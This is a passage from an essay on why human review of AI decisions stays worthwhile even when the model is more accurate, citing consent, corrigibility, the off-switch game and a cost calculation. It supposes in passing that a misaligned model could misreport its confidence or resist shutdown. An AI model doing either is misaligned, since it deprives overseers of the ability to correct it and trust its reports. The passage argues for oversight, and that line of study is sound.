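Legitimacy is a reason to keep human oversight even when the model is more accurate, because some decisions belong to a particular person or institution. A patient may refuse an operation that a model correctly predicts would help, and a defendant may be entitled to a decision by a judge even if a model makes fewer mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that legal and ethical reasons can rule out full automation, in which case a human-AI team should be compared with people working alone. The model should then defer based on the kind of decision,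 since being 99% sure of a patient's best interests doesn't give it the patient's consent. For approval to be more than a formality, the person also needs enough time and information to refuse.

**Protection against a misaligned model.** Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such interventions are still needed when the model is more accurate than its reviewers, because a more capable model with the wrong goals can do more damage. The model's stated confidence is a poor trigger for human review here too, since a misaligned model could misreport it.

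Reviewers can provide this protection even if they are much less accurate than the model. Suppose a review and a wrongly stopped harmless output each count as a loss of one unit, and a disastrous output counts as a loss of 100,000. A reviewer who recognises only 20% of disastrous outputs and wrongly stops 5% of the rest is worth employing if more than about one output in 19,000 is disastrous. If we counted only the number of errors, the same reviewer would make the system far worse.

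The reviewer's decision must also take effect when the model disagrees. In the off-switch game, the model's incentive to accept shutdown depends on its estimates of human values and human error, and those estimates may be wrong. Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.
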